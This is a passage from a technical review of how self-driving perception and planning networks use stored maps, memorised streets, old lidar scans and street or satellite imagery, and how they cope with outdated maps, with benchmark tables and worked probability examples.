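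Overlap cannot explain all the results in the table, though. MapTracker scored 12.8 points lower with 0.9% overlap than with 2.1%, and such a small difference could hardly cause that drop. The two divisions use different test streets, and some streets are harder to map. A 5-metre limit also misses some overlap, since a car on the opposite side of a wide road may be farther away and still detect the same kerbs.

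Even the best of these results fall far short of what a car would need if it relied on the drawn map alone. *Uncertainty-Instructed Structure Injection for Generalizable HD Map Construction* (2025), which tests on separate regions, concludes that "a large gap" remains before real-world use.

### Driving on pictures from other days

In August 2026, Löwens and colleagues at Bosch and the University of Lübeck tested how much of a planner's benchmark score depends on seeing the traffic in front of it. For memory, they used a library of camera features from other drives at the same place, which is separate from both the short-term memory of a drive and the network's weights.

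The researchers ran DrivoR's image network over the training drives and stored the 64 tokens for each frame, together with the car's position and heading. In the test, the planner received no images of the current scene. Instead, the program looked up as many as ten stored frames from within 20 metres, at most one from each training drive. A small network compressed each frame to eight tokens and added the frame's position relative to the car. The planner, retrained on this kind of input, used these tokens, the route command and the car's current motion. The stored frames could show a crossing or a lane layout, but not a pedestrian who was on the crossing during the test. Most of them were recorded weeks before or after it.

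| Test | Live cameras | Stored frames only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM, version 1 | 93.7 | 91.1 | 72.9 |
| NAVSIM, version 2 | 46.7 | 45.0 | 28.3 |
| HUGSIM, closed loop | 36.4 | 32.2 | 29.1 |
| RealEngine, closed loop | 88.2 | 72.3 | 55.1 |
| RealEngine, with added road users | 53.8 | 28.1 | 39.2 |
| Bench2Drive, driving score | 61.0 | 34.7 | 11.6 |
| Bench2Drive, success rate | 30.5% | 9.5% | 2.4% |

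On NAVSIM the planner scored almost as well without live cameras, partly because it could infer the situation from the car's own motion. If the recorded driver had already begun to brake, that motion and a stored picture of a crossing were enough for the planner to keep braking for the rest of the four-second plan. The planner also drove more slowly where traffic was usually dense, which avoided collisions in a short test. Its progress score fell from 90.0 to 86.0, the only part of the overall score to drop much.

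Bench2Drive starts each route with the car standing still, so its initial motion reveals nothing, and the routes last much longer. There the planner hit more pedestrians and ran more red lights, and it completed only 21 of 220 routes without an infraction. In RealEngine's test with added road users, the planner did worse with stored frames than with no picture at all. It may have driven on too confidently because the stored frames showed the road but not the traffic, though the test had only 21 cases.

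The experiment shows that a planner can score high on NAVSIM without seeing the traffic, so a high NAVSIM score is weak evidence that a planner responds to other road users. These results don't prove that driving models rely on memory more than on perception. Ordinary DrivoR has no library of earlier drives, and with its cameras on it did better in nearly every test.

Stored camera features also replaced live images better than an HD map did, scoring 91.1 against 86.6 on the first version of NAVSIM. Löwens and colleagues suggest that the features carry information beyond lane geometry, such as how crowded a place usually is. Giving the planner both live cameras and stored frames left its NAVSIM score at 93.7 and raised its Bench2Drive driving score from 61.0 to 63.2.

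They also tested whether the planner had memorised places in its weights. NAVSIM's training and test drives overlap heavily, so they retrained the normal, camera-based DrivoR without any data from Pittsburgh and tested it there. Its score rose slightly, from 39.0 to 42.7. A similar test with two Bench2Drive towns gave 61.0 and 61.2. Unlike the mapping networks, this planner had not relied on memorised streets. One likely reason is that a short plan needs only a rough idea of the road, while the mapping score requires every line to lie within 1.5 metres.

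### What this means for a claim to drive anywhere

A driving system with no map file can still carry something like a map in its weights. Results from streets that a company's cars drive every day therefore can't show that its system works anywhere, because the network may have learned those streets in training. That claim needs tests on streets outside the training data. A map in the weights would also go out of date when a junction is rebuilt, just like a stored one, but nobody could look up the faulty entry, see its date or correct it without retraining.

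The size of the effect in nuScenes is weak evidence of its size in a large fleet. nuScenes covers only 5 square kilometres, and MapTRv2's drop of about 46 points there shrank to 10 on Argoverse 2, which covers about 17. A fleet that records driving across a whole country would see far more kinds of junction, so its network would gain less from memorising any one of them. MP3 and DrivoR both show that a planner can drive on streets it never trained on, at least in simulation.

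Place memory might help a robotaxi that serves one city, as it helps a local driver. It becomes a problem when results from that city are treated as evidence of how well the system drives elsewhere.

A direct test of the claim would run the same software on streets common in the training data and on streets of similar difficulty absent from it, then compare how often a person has to intervene. The difficulty has to be similar because a network could do well on unfamiliar streets that happen to be simple. The drives would also have to be long and busy enough to require reactions to traffic, or a planner could do well on road layout alone. Matching intervention rates would give the claim real support. None of these studies ran that comparison on public roads.

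## Giving the network a stored map

A map that a network draws live ends about 30 metres ahead of the car, and it gets worse in the dark, in snow and behind parked vans. Many researchers therefore also give the network a stored map, called a map prior, as input. Older planners treat every line on their HD map as correct. A network with a map prior learns in training how much to rely on the stored lines and how much on the cameras.

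### From a position to a fused map

The published systems store very different things but use them in much the same way, several times a second:

1. The car finds its position and heading on the stored map.
2. It uses that position to fetch the stored data for the place.
3. It shifts and rotates the data to fit its own position and heading, so that a stored kerb falls on the part of the live grid where the same kerb should appear.
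4. The network fuses the stored data with its live features and works from the result.
5. In some systems, the car then writes its new observations back to the store for the next trip.

Fetching is usually a matter of arithmetic. Peng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Uni-PrevPredMap*, divide the ground into square tiles and number them by position:

$$(i, j) = \left(\left\lfloor \frac{E}{l} \right\rfloor,\; \left\lfloor \frac{N}{l} \right\rfloor\right)$$

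$E$ and $N$ are the car's distances east and north in metres from a fixed origin, and $l$ is the side length of a tile, which equals the length of the area the network maps (60 metres). A car 10 metres from the western edge of its tile also fetches the tile to the west, so that its map doesn't stop at the edge.

A network can fuse a stored map with its live bird's-eye-view grid by adding the stored data to each cell and letting a few convolutional layers combine the two. These layers mix each cell with its neighbours, so they can absorb a small misalignment. The network can also use cross-attention, in which each patch of the live grid takes features from the stored patches that fit it best. Uni-PrevPredMap also uses the stored lines to set the starting values of its map queries, so the search for a lane divider begins where a divider probably is.

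### What half a metre of error does

Suppose the lanes are 3.5 metres wide and the car's position estimate is half a metre too far to the left. Every stored line then appears half a metre to the right of the real one. A network with a clear live view can still match a stored divider to the correct real one, which is 0.5 metres away, because the next is 3 metres away. But a car 1.9 metres wide that steered for the middle of the stored lane would have 0.3 metres of space on its right and 1.3 on its left, instead of 0.8 on each side.

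A heading error shifts distant points more than near ones. An error of 2.5 degrees moves a point 30 metres ahead sideways by 1.3 metres. If the half-metre error points the same way, the stored divider is 1.8 metres off. That is more than half a lane, so it lies closer to the neighbouring real divider than to the one it represents.

Shon, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026), in *D2HDMap*, measured the effect on a network from Nissan whose store holds lane centrelines. They added random errors to the car's position and scored the live map on nuScenes streets that were absent from the training data:

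| Typical position error | mAP, trained on exact positions | mAP, trained on positions with errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.8 | 44.8 |
| 0.5 m | 39.1 | 38.8 |
| 1 m | 32.2 | 36.0 |
| 2 m | 26.0 | 31.8 |

The network scored 37.8 with no stored centrelines, so a stored map barely helped at half a metre of error, and at a metre it made results worse, even for a network trained on such errors. Not all of the loss comes from the centrelines, because the network also records its own earlier predictions, and the same errors misplace those too.

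### Six kinds of store

| Store | What it holds | Cost and gaps |
|---|---|---|
| HD map | Lane lines, kerbs, crossings, signals and rules | Survey drives with lidar, then annotation by hand, repeated as roads change |
| Navigation map | Roads and how they connect | Cheap and available almost everywhere, but no lane widths or kerb positions |
| Satellite images | Markings and road edges from above | No annotation, but trees, buildings and parked vehicles hide parts of the road |
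| Driving lines | The path vehicles take along each lane | Less work than an HD map, but little information about crossings |
| Learned features from earlier trips | Whatever the network found useful in training | Gigabytes for a small district, in a form that people cannot read or correct |
| Street-level photographs | Markings, kerbs and buildings from a driver's viewpoint | No annotation, but some photographs are old, missing or out of place |

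Navigation maps are the cheapest of these, but they may add nothing near the car. *SatMap* (Mazumder and Flohr, 2026) lists a version of the mapping network MapTR that takes a navigation map as a second input. It scored 49.4 mAP on the standard 60-by-30-metre area, against 50.3 for MapTR without the map. A road centreline does not show where the lane dividers are, and the cameras can usually see them within 30 metres. A navigation map should help more at a junction hidden by a bus, and it can show the route well beyond the cameras' range.

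Unlike the other stores, a store of learned features works only with the network that produced it. If engineers retrain the part of the network that produces the features, they have to rebuild the store from the recorded drives.

### Features from earlier trips

*Neural Map Prior for Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced one of the first stored maps that a network both reads and writes. The map is a grid over the whole city that starts empty and holds 256 numbers for each cell of 0.3 by 0.3 metres. When a car arrives, the network computes a live grid from its cameras and fetches the stored grid for the same ground. To fuse the two, patches of the live grid, each 3 by 3 metres, draw features from the stored patches through cross-attention. The network also learns a set of numbers for each position around the car, which let it rely on the cameras close by, where they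 are accurate, and on the stored map farther away.

A second component, a gated recurrent unit, then decides how much of the store to change:

$$p_t = (1 - z_t)\,p_{t-1} + z_t\,\tilde p_t$$

$p_{t-1}$ is the old stored value, $\tilde p_t$ is the proposed new one, and $z_t$ is a learned weight between 0 and 1 for each cell. If $z_t$ is too high, one bad view through a wet lens can corrupt the stored map. If it is too low, the map keeps a road layout that no longer exists. In the paper's illustrated examples, $z_t$ was high where the live view was good and low at intersections and far from the car.

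The team added this store to four existing mapping networks and tested them on nuScenes. They scored three of them by intersection over union, the area where the drawn and true maps overlap divided by the area either one covers. BEVFormer, the best of the three, rose from 43.0 to 48.5 out of 100, and the other two gained 4.3 and 5.0 points. The fourth, VectorMapNet, which draws lines, rose from 40.9 to 44.8 in mean average precision (mAP).

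Some of this gain did not depend on earlier trips. The team took a version of BEVFormer without short-term memory and added a simplified store, limited to what the car had seen on the same drive. The score rose by 2.3 points. When the store also included other drives, the total gain was 3.8 points. So about three fifths of the improvement came from remembering the current drive, which a network with an ordinary short-term memory can already do.

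The result on unfamiliar streets is more encouraging. When the team split the Boston drives so that training and test streets did not overlap, the network scored only 22.2 without the stored map and 6.9 points higher with it. A stored map helps more when the network cannot rely on streets it memorised in training.

The stored Boston map covers 2 by 1.5 kilometres. It takes 11 GB, or nearly 4 GB per square kilometre, without the tiles that contain no road, and would take 38 GB with them. A car can download tiles as it needs them, so it does not have to carry the whole map.

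#### Detecting people with old lidar scans

The same idea can help a car detect road users, even though those seen on earlier trips have since moved on. At a distance, a lidar may return only a few tens of points from a small child, too few to distinguish the child from a small tree. *Hindsight is 20/20* (You, Luo and colleagues, 2022), from Cornell and Ohio State universities, used earlier trips to resolve such cases. Something that stood in the same spot on every earlier trip is probably a tree, while a sparse cluster of points where people have come and gone is more likely to be a person.

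HINDSIGHT prepares its store in advance. For each earlier trip, it merges the lidar scans from a 20-metre stretch of road into one dense cloud of points. A network converts each cloud into a 3D grid with 64 numbers per occupied cell, and the system combines the grids from up to five trips by keeping the largest value in each position. On the road, the system looks up the 64 numbers stored for each new lidar point's location, attaches them to the point, and passes the points to an ordinary detector. The earlier scans need no labels.

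Yurong You and colleagues tested four detectors on the Lyft Level 5 dataset, with separate streets for training and testing. Adding a stored map raised average precision for pedestrians within 80 metres by 20 to 26 points for every detector, including PointRCNN, which went from 22.1 to 43.7. The gain for cars was 4.5 to 7.7 points. On nuScenes, which has sparser lidar, PointRCNN's pedestrian score rose from 10.7 to 17.3.

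Even a simple store that recorded only whether each cell had contained anything raised the pedestrian score from 22.1 to 36.4. Two earlier trips gave nearly the full benefit. Position errors of up to 0.2 metres had little effect, but errors of about a metre lowered the score to 16.7, below that of the detector with no store.

Looking up the features took 3.4 milliseconds. Each stored grid covers about 90 by 80 metres and takes up 32 MB before compression. The system needs one grid for every 10 metres of road, so a kilometre takes up about 3.2 GB.

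The datasets contain mostly mild weather, and You and colleagues warn that a snowstorm or an accident could make the old scans misleading. James (2022) reports in *Cornell algorithms help self-driving cars learn from own memories* that the group also drove a 15-kilometre loop around Ithaca, New York, 40 times in 18 months, including in snow, to collect data for testing such conditions.

### Photographs from the street and from above

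The stored data need not come from self-driving cars. In *Spatial Retrieval Augmented Autonomous Driving*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used Google Street View. For each moment in nuScenes, their program finds the panorama nearest the car and cuts from it images that match the direction and lens of each of the car's cameras. About 92% of the moments in the validation set had a usable photograph. Most of the rest had a photograph of the wrong place, such as the road under a bridge when the car was on top.

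The network processes the photographs with the same layers as the live images and fuses them through cross-attention:

$$F' = F + w \cdot \text{CrossAttn}(F,\, F_{\text{geo}})$$

$F$ is the live top-down grid and $F_{\text{geo}}$ holds the features of the stored photographs. The weight $w$, between 0 and 1, comes from a small network that takes the distance to where the photograph was taken and a measure of how closely the stored and live features match. To train it, the team checked the photographs by hand and marked 1,800 cases as misaligned. When $w$ is near zero, the main network relies almost entirely on its live sensors.

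They tested the photographs on five tasks. Four of them concern perception and simulation:

| Task and measure | Base network | Without photographs | With photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live map, mAP | MapTR | 59.3 | 72.7 |
| Live map, mAP | MapTRv2 | 68.7 | 78.2 |
| Occupied space, intersection over union | FB-OCC | 39.1 | 39.7 |
| Object detection, mAP | BEVFormer | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Generated driving video, distance from real video (lower is better) | UniMLVG | 36.1 | 30.0 |

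Photographs of an empty street help a network draw the street but do almost nothing to help it detect the people and cars there now. HINDSIGHT's stored features did help with detection, probably because they came from several trips and so, unlike a single photograph, could show which objects stay put.

Satellite images gave an even larger gain in live mapping. SatMap crops the image to the car's surroundings, processes it with a separate network and fuses it with the camera grid through convolution. This raised MapTR's score from 50.3 to 67.8, while adding live lidar raised it to 62.5. Lidar was better for road boundaries, which trees and buildings often hide from above. Replacing convolution with cross-attention from the map queries, while keeping the same satellite network, lowered the score to 57.3.

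The reported gains from both kinds of image are probably too high, because both sets of results use the original nuScenes split, in which training and test streets overlap. Live images of a street differ from one drive to the next, but the stored photograph or satellite image can be identical in training and testing, so a network could learn which lines belong to which picture. Neural Map Prior and HINDSIGHT still improved results when the training and test streets were separate, which makes their smaller gains more convincing.

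### Stored lines

Uni-PrevPredMap, from researchers at the Chinese companies Ruqi Mobility and GAC, stores two kinds of lines in its tiles, those the network drew earlier and those from an HD map that may be old or inaccurate. Peng and colleagues turn both into pictures on the ground grid and feed them to the network together. During driving, the network writes a line back to its tile only if its confidence in that line is above 0.9.

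The main idea is in the training. On half of the examples the network receives no stored lines at all. On 30% it receives only its own earlier lines, and on 20% it also receives the HD map. Before using the map, the program moves about half of its lines by up to 6 metres in each direction, so the network cannot succeed by copying them. One trained network then has to cope with every combination, as these nuScenes results show:

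| Stored lines available in the test | mAP | Frames per second |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.9 | 14.2 |
| HD map only | 71.3 | 13.1 |
| Own earlier lines only | 74.0 | 12.2 |
| Both | 80.9 | 11.5 |

The earlier lines and the stored map each add about as much with the other as without it, so they seem to supply different information. The earlier lines cover the road behind and beside the car, and the map also covers the road ahead. On Argoverse 2, the map raised the score from 72.3 to 79.4.

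A comparison version always trained with a map scored 82.9 with the map and 16.6 without it, because it had learned to copy the map. The version with varied training scored two points lower with the map and 57 points higher without it.

The 80.9 still overstates how well the method works. The "imperfect" map was the dataset's own HD map with some of its lines moved, so about half of the lines exactly matched the ones the network had to draw. An old map of a real city would contain other kinds of error.

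#### Inferring dividers from driving lines

D2HDMap keeps this design but replaces the HD map with drivelines, one along the middle of each lane. In a 3.5-metre lane, the network can infer a divider or kerb about 1.75 metres to either side of the driveline, even where a truck hides the paint. Unlike an HD map, drivelines do not include the lines the network has to draw, so it cannot produce those lines by copying its input.

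On separate nuScenes streets, D2HDMap scored 44.8 mAP, against 35.6 for MapDiffusion, the best mapless network that Shon and colleagues list. It was better at dividers (48.6 against 31.4) and road boundaries (63.3 against 42.4), but worse at pedestrian crossings (22.4 against 32.9), which run across the lanes. Removing the drivelines in the test cut its 9-point lead by 7 points. The same kind of network scored 80.7 with a full and exact HD map in the store, but only because the map contained the answers, and it scored 38.4 when the map was missing.

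The Argoverse 2 results are hard to use because the paper reports the benefit of the drivelines as 10.2 points in its table but 1.6 in its text.

Shon and colleagues took the drivelines from the lane centrelines in each dataset's own map, not from recorded drives as the name suggests. Lines recorded from real traffic would be less tidy, since drivers cut corners and swing out around parked vans, and no result shows how much of the gain would remain with such lines.

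### Distance, darkness and rain

Stored maps should help most where live sensing is weakest. The evidence for this is mixed, even for weather, where two of the systems have figures:

| System and measure | Conditions | Without the store | With the store | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Map Prior, intersection over union | Normal | 43.6 | 48.8 | 5.2 |
| | Rain | 40.6 | 46.5 | 5.9 |
| | Night | 40.4 | 48.1 | 7.7 |
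| | Rain at night | 34.5 | 37.4 | 2.9 |
| SatMap, mAP | Sunny | 62.1 | 76.1 | 14.0 |
| | Cloudy | 60.5 | 80.2 | 19.7 |
| | Rain | 52.8 | 56.2 | 3.4 |

With Neural Map Prior, the network drew maps at night almost as well as in normal conditions, and the score for pedestrian crossings rose by 12.6 points. The gain on rainy nights was small, which Xiong and colleagues attribute to a shortage of earlier drives and test samples.

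SatMap gained least in rain. Mazumder and Flohr explain that their network uses the satellite image to improve its camera features, so it cannot fully make up for camera images blurred by rain. Neural Map Prior can rely on its stored map where the live view is poor, which may explain the difference, though no experiment has compared the two designs directly.

The gains show no clear pattern with distance either. HINDSIGHT's gains for cars were 0.7 to 3.5 points within 30 metres and 8.9 to 13.2 points between 50 and 80 metres, as expected, since lidar returns fewer points from farther away. But Neural Map Prior gained 5.5 points on an area 60 metres long, 4.4 at 100 metres and 4.7 at 160. SatMap's gain shrank from 17.5 points to 12.3 when the map reached 50 metres ahead instead of 30. At 60 metres ahead it still scored 54.6, higher than MapTR's score at 30 metres without the satellite image.

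The evidence is weakest for blocked views, the main reason for having a stored map in city traffic. Peng, Shon, Jia and their colleagues all show scenes in which the stored data restored a line behind a truck or a row of cars, but these are selected pictures. None of the scores measures hidden lines separately from visible ones.

### Forecasting other road users

A better map is useful to a car only if it leads to better decisions. Those decisions depend partly on forecasting where other vehicles will go, which in turn depends on the lanes they are in. Having a map clearly improves these forecasts. *Mind the map!* (2023) cites a 10% loss in accuracy for a common forecasting method without an informative HD map. *Exploring Navigation Maps for Learning-Based Motion Prediction* (2023) found that even a navigation map significantly improved two forecasting networks compared with no map.

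It is less clear whether the map has to be stored. *VectorMapNet* (2022) gave one forecasting network three different inputs: past movements alone, past movements with the true HD map, and past movements with a map drawn live. The live map helped greatly, and the share of cases in which none of the network's six guesses came close differed by only 0.2 points between the live map and the true one. *Using Language and Road Manuals to Inform Map Reconstruction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes two studies with similar results on nuScenes. Forecasts from one live map came very close to forecasts from the HD map, and forecasts from another, which also included lane centrelines, were better. By contrast, *Towards Collaborative Joint Perception and Prediction* (2026) cites work by Xu and colleagues in which carefully made HD maps consistently beat both live maps and no map.

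The tests that favour live maps give a stored map little chance to show its advantage. They forecast three seconds ahead, and a vehicle at 25 mph travels 33 metres in that time, so it hardly leaves the area the live map covers. On nuScenes, part of a live map's accuracy may also come from streets that the network memorised.

Mistakes in a live map can do more harm than gaps. *Uncertainty Matters* (2026) points out that forecasting networks usually treat the map as certain. If the mapping network wrongly draws a sharp turn, the forecast will follow it with high confidence. In *Producing and Leveraging Online Map Uncertainty in Trajectory Prediction* (2024), Gu, Song and colleagues had the mapping network estimate the uncertainty of the lines it drew and pass the estimates to the forecasting network, which improved forecasts on nuScenes by up to 15%.

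### Planning with a stored map

The tests of Neural Map Prior, HINDSIGHT, Uni-PrevPredMap, SatMap and D2HDMap covered only mapping or the detection of road users, so the effect of these stores on driving is unknown. Jia and colleagues also tested the Street View photographs on a fifth task, planning, where the benefit almost disappeared. They added the photographs to the planner VAD and ran the usual open-loop test on nuScenes. The L2 error was 0.64 metres with and without the photographs. The collision rate fell from 0.37% to 0.36%, a difference of less than one plan in the whole validation set.

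In the night scenes, the collision rate fell from 0.55% to 0.48%, which the paper presents as a gain in safety. Even if the whole validation set had been recorded at night, that difference would be only about four plans. The rate three seconds ahead, where most collisions occur, stayed at 1.30%.

Map accuracy rose by ten points or more, but planning did not measurably improve. This is partly because a planner can score well on the test from the car's own motion. The planners may also use the map too little for a better one to help. *MAP* (2025) argues that UniAD, VAD and SparseDrive either make too little use of the live map or do not examine what it contributes to the plan.

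A stored map has a much larger effect on a planner that depends on it. When Löwens and colleagues removed the cameras from the planner DrivoR and gave it nearby HD map elements instead, it recovered about two thirds of the score it had lost without cameras, on both versions of NAVSIM. This shows how much of a four-second plan follows from the road layout. It is weak evidence that a stored map helps a car whose cameras are working. When the team added stored camera frames to the live cameras, DrivoR improved only slightly.

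The planner MP3 normally estimates the map and route itself. Casas and colleagues replaced these estimates with the true map and route and retrained only the planning part. The planner then always followed its route. They add that leaving the route is sometimes an easier way to avoid a collision than changing speed, so following the route more closely does not necessarily reduce collisions.

A stored map can also hold local driving habits. In *Dynamically local-enhancement planner for large-scale autonomous driving*, Deng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) encoded recorded traffic at each location as a short list of numbers and attached it to the HD map. A planner trained by reinforcement learning reads the numbers for its current location, which could reflect, for example, that drivers merging there leave small gaps. The training program hid these numbers in half of the cases so that the planner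 could also drive without them.

The planner was tested in closed loop in the CARLA simulator, at a highway, a roundabout, an unprotected left turn and a merge. It did better on safety and comfort than planners without such a store, although a network four times its size, with specialised parts for different locations, made the most progress along the route. This is more direct evidence for planning than the open-loop results, but the simulation suited the method because the other cars at each place drove in one fixed style, which is what the store records. On a real street, drivers at the same merge can be aggressive at 8 a.m. and relaxed at noon.

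## When the stored map is out of date

Most of the gains from stored maps were measured in tests where the map matched the road or nearly did. But a crew may have moved the kerb since the survey, and a network that relies on the stored map will draw the kerb where it used to be.

### How often roads change

Bateman and colleagues at Nuro write that HD maps proved practical because most road changes were isolated and happened near construction sites. Driverless-car companies had worried that roads would change too often, but they found that their cars could detect a change on the road and that staff could repair the map later.

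Lambert and Hays (2021), in *Trust, but Verify*, measured the rate with test cars from the self-driving company Argo AI. They divided the maps of six US cities into 30-metre squares and took the squares that the cars had visited at least five times in five months. They then counted those with a change to a crosswalk or the lane layout. The last column multiplies their rates by the 167 squares on a 5-kilometre route:

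| City | Squares changed in five months, per 1,000 | Changed squares expected on a 5 km route |
|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | 6.8 | 1.1 |
| Detroit | 5.6 | 0.9 |
| Washington, D.C. | 4.6 | 0.8 |
| Miami | 3.8 | 0.6 |
| Austin | 0.9 | 0.15 |
| Palo Alto | 0.7 | 0.12 |

Changes cluster because repainting one road alters many squares at once, so most routes would encounter no change and a few would encounter several. A car in daily operation encountered changes much less often than the table suggests. Lambert and Hays estimate the chance of being in a changed square at any given time at about 0.0055%, or one in 18,000.

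Lambert and Hays included only permanent changes in their rates. They note that temporary changes, such as lanes closed for construction, are far more frequent in cities, and argue that the car's object detectors should handle cones and barriers.

### Nuro's test on real changes

Because real changes are rare, researchers usually train networks on correct maps that they have altered artificially. *Mind the map!* (2023) moved each map element by about a metre in one version, and in another deleted half of the crossings and lane dividers and added some false crossings. The network has to output the true map, so in principle it learns to use its sensor data to correct the stored map.

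*Exploring Real World Map Change Generalization of Prior-Informed HD Map Prediction Models* (Bateman, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tests whether this skill carries over to real changes. Its network combines cameras and lidar and, like Uni-PrevPredMap, starts its map queries from the stored lines. It draws lane centres, lane dividers, road boundaries and driveways in a 90-metre square around the car.

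The network trained on more than 13,700 scenes from Houston and Mountain View. A program altered the stored maps in seven ways. It removed lines, duplicated them or gave them the wrong type. It moved single points, whole lines or the entire map, and it warped the map smoothly so that neighbouring lines moved together.

For the real test, the team compared Nuro's 2020 map with its 2023 map and chose areas where the change was large enough to require new survey data. This produced 1,240 scenes of 30 seconds each, recorded in the second half of 2023. The network received the 2020 map and had to draw the 2023 one. A separate test used lightly altered maps of areas that were not in the training data. These are the mAP scores for some of the 25 training settings:

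| Stored maps in training | Artificial changes | Real changes |
|---|---|---|
| Never altered | 89.8 | 82.4 |
| Small alterations of every kind except warping | 99.3 | 85.7 |
| Same, with larger position errors (0.5 m and 0.5°) | 99.4 | 86.5 |
| Same, with 40% of lines removed | 98.3 | 84.4 |
| Same, with 80% of lines removed | 60.1 | 60.7 |
| All lines removed | 65.8 | 69.5 |

The network in the first row had learned to copy the old map, but it still scored 82.4 on real changes because most lines in a changed scene had stayed where they were. The best setting raised the score to 86.5, recovering less than a quarter of the remaining 17.6 points. On artificial changes, the same setting recovered nearly all of what copying lost. The 86.5 slightly overstates performance because it is the best of 25 results on the same real scenes.

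In the example scenes, the network correctly drew a new driveway and a reshaped kerb. Where the city had added medians to an intersection or built a new road, its drawing stayed close to the 2020 map. These are four selected scenes, and the scores do not separate small changes from large ones.

Bateman and colleagues suspect that the stored map is so reliable, even after artificial damage, that direct observation can be the noisier signal. Removing more lines in training did not fix this, and the score on real changes fell gradually and then collapsed.

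Unlike real changes, most artificial ones are also logically inconsistent with the sensor data, as *M3TR* (2024) points out. When a city builds a median, the lanes beside it usually shift or narrow, but a program that moves lines at random may move one divider and leave its neighbours in place. *M3TR* avoids this problem by hiding selected types of map element and leaving the rest correct.

### Later tests

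Peng and colleagues tested Uni-PrevPredMap on nuScenes with several kinds of damage to the stored map. The network had been trained with only one kind of damage, in which individual lines were moved by up to 6 metres.

| Stored map in the test | mAP |
|---|---|
| Perfect | 85.6 |
| Up to ten lines added | 85.2 |
| Up to ten lines deleted | 82.5 |
| Individual lines moved by up to 9 m | 80.3 |
| Whole map rotated by up to 15° | 77.0 |
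| Whole map moved by up to 9 m | 74.6 |
| No map | 74.0 |

The network did at least as well with each of these damaged maps as with no map. Peng and colleagues also simulated an outdated map by mirroring the true one along the car's initial direction of travel. In their example scenes, the map the network drew followed the real road rather than the mirrored one.

The mirrored map is probably an easier test than a real outdated map. Nearly every line in it conflicts with the camera images, so the whole map is easy to reject. Nuro's network failed at a junction with one new median, where most stored lines still fit and the network had to reject only a few.

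In *ArgoTweak*, Wild, Valencia and Jensfelt (2025) built a small public benchmark that pairs genuinely outdated maps with sensor data, although Peng and colleagues later wrote that none existed. They took 111 scenes with real changes from Lambert and Hays's collection and drew the missing up-to-date maps. For training, they edited the maps of 697 other scenes by hand to resemble real roadworks, for example by widening a road, adding a merge or reserving a lane for buses. They also labelled what had happened to each map element.

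One network was trained on these realistic edits and another on edits made by a script. Both had to detect changes in artificially edited scenes and in real ones. The script-trained network was 36.0 points less accurate on the real scenes than on the edited ones, while the network trained on realistic edits was only 3.5 points less accurate. Realistic edits therefore gave a much better forecast of how a network would do on real changes.

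A network can have a small gap and still do poorly on both sets. Five versions trained on the hand-made edits scored 77 to 81 mAP on unchanged elements and only 10 to 20 on changed ones. The score for changed elements is strict, since an element counts only if the network also detects that it has changed.

This weakness is hard to see in ordinary mAP because most map elements have not changed. Networks trained with random noise, random deletions, scripted edits and hand-made edits all scored between 71.5 and 77.7, but in the example scenes only the network trained on hand-made edits drew complex changes.

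### How much one conflicting look proves

When live sensing conflicts with the stored map once, trusting the map is often correct. Suppose a stored lane divider is right 99.5% of the time, which is close to the rate for Washington after five months, and live sensing reports a conflict in 95% of real changes and 5% of unchanged scenes. Out of 100,000 dividers, 500 are wrong, and sensing flags 475 of them. It also flags 4,975 of the 99,500 that are right. Only 475 of the 5,450 flagged dividers, or about 9%, have changed.

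Further looks add evidence quickly if they are independent. After $n$ independent looks that all report a conflict, the odds that the map is wrong are

$$\frac{P(\text{wrong})}{P(\text{right})} = \frac{0.005}{0.995}\times\left(\frac{0.95}{0.05}\right)^{n}$$

Each look multiplies the odds by 19, so two looks give a probability of about 64% and three give about 97%.

The car can slow down before it has confirmed that the map is out of date. If ignoring a real change is 20 times as bad as slowing down for nothing, slowing is worthwhile once the probability of a change passes about 5%, so a single look is enough. But a car at 25 mph crosses about 22 of Lambert and Hays's squares a minute. If each square gave a false alarm 5% of the time, the car would slow down for nothing about once a minute.

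Real detectors are much weaker than the one in this example. Lambert and Hays trained a network to compare the camera image with a picture of the stored map drawn from the same viewpoint. Their best version detected 72% of real changes and correctly identified 74% of unchanged scenes. One report of a change multiplies the odds that the map is out of date by only 2.8, which raises the probability from 0.5% to 1.4%. It would take six independent reports to pass 50% and nine to pass 97%.

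That detector had also trained on artificial changes. Its accuracy, averaged over changed and unchanged scenes, was 84% on artificial changes and 73% on real ones. Lambert and Hays concluded that such a network was still far from accurate enough to use in a car.

### Frames are not independent looks

At ten frames per second, three frames take 0.3 seconds, so the car could overrule its map almost at once if each frame were independent evidence. But a strip of tar that looks like a lane line in one frame will probably look like one in the next. When the same cause affects every frame equally, later frames add no evidence, and the probability stays at 9%. A system that treated those frames as independent would wrongly reject about one in 20 correct map elements.

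Most cases fall between these extremes. A common approximation for the number of independent looks that $n$ frames are worth is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between frames, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). A car at 25 mph with a live map that reaches 30 metres ahead has 2.7 seconds, or 27 frames, before it reaches the place in question. With a correlation of 0.5, those frames are worth 1.9 looks and raise the probability to about 60%. With a correlation of 0.9, they are worth 1.1 looks and raise it to about 12%. These correlations are illustrations, not measurements.

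The car gets better evidence from a different view. As it gets closer, the tar stops looking like paint, or the kerb emerges from behind a van. This takes seconds, and the car has to keep its running estimate for that kerb the whole time, so overruling a stored map depends on short-term memory. A car with a one-second memory at 25 mph can combine only views from within 11 metres of each other. If the network deletes its estimate when a passing bus hides the kerb, as PredMapNet can with a hidden lane divider, it has to start again from 0.5%.

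The memory also has to keep sensor observations separate from the network's conclusions about them. Several of the networks with stored maps save the maps they draw and read them again later. If a network draws a false line and then reads it back as stored information, it uses the same mistaken observation as evidence twice.

### Preparing a network for a wrong map

One remedy is to train the network with maps that are sometimes missing or wrong. *NavMapFusion* (2025) tested this with navigation maps on an area 100 metres long, using separate streets for training and testing. The network scored 22.4 mAP with no map and 26.6 with one. When the test randomly removed more than 70% of the roads from the map, the network did worse than with no map. Hiding 10% of the roads during training gave the best results overall.

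Supplying the navigation map from a different scene lowered the score more, from 26.6 to 17.8. A version trained with a wrong map in 10% of its examples scored 24.7 with the right map and 24.0 with a wrong one. The two scores are close partly because the network had learned to use the map less.

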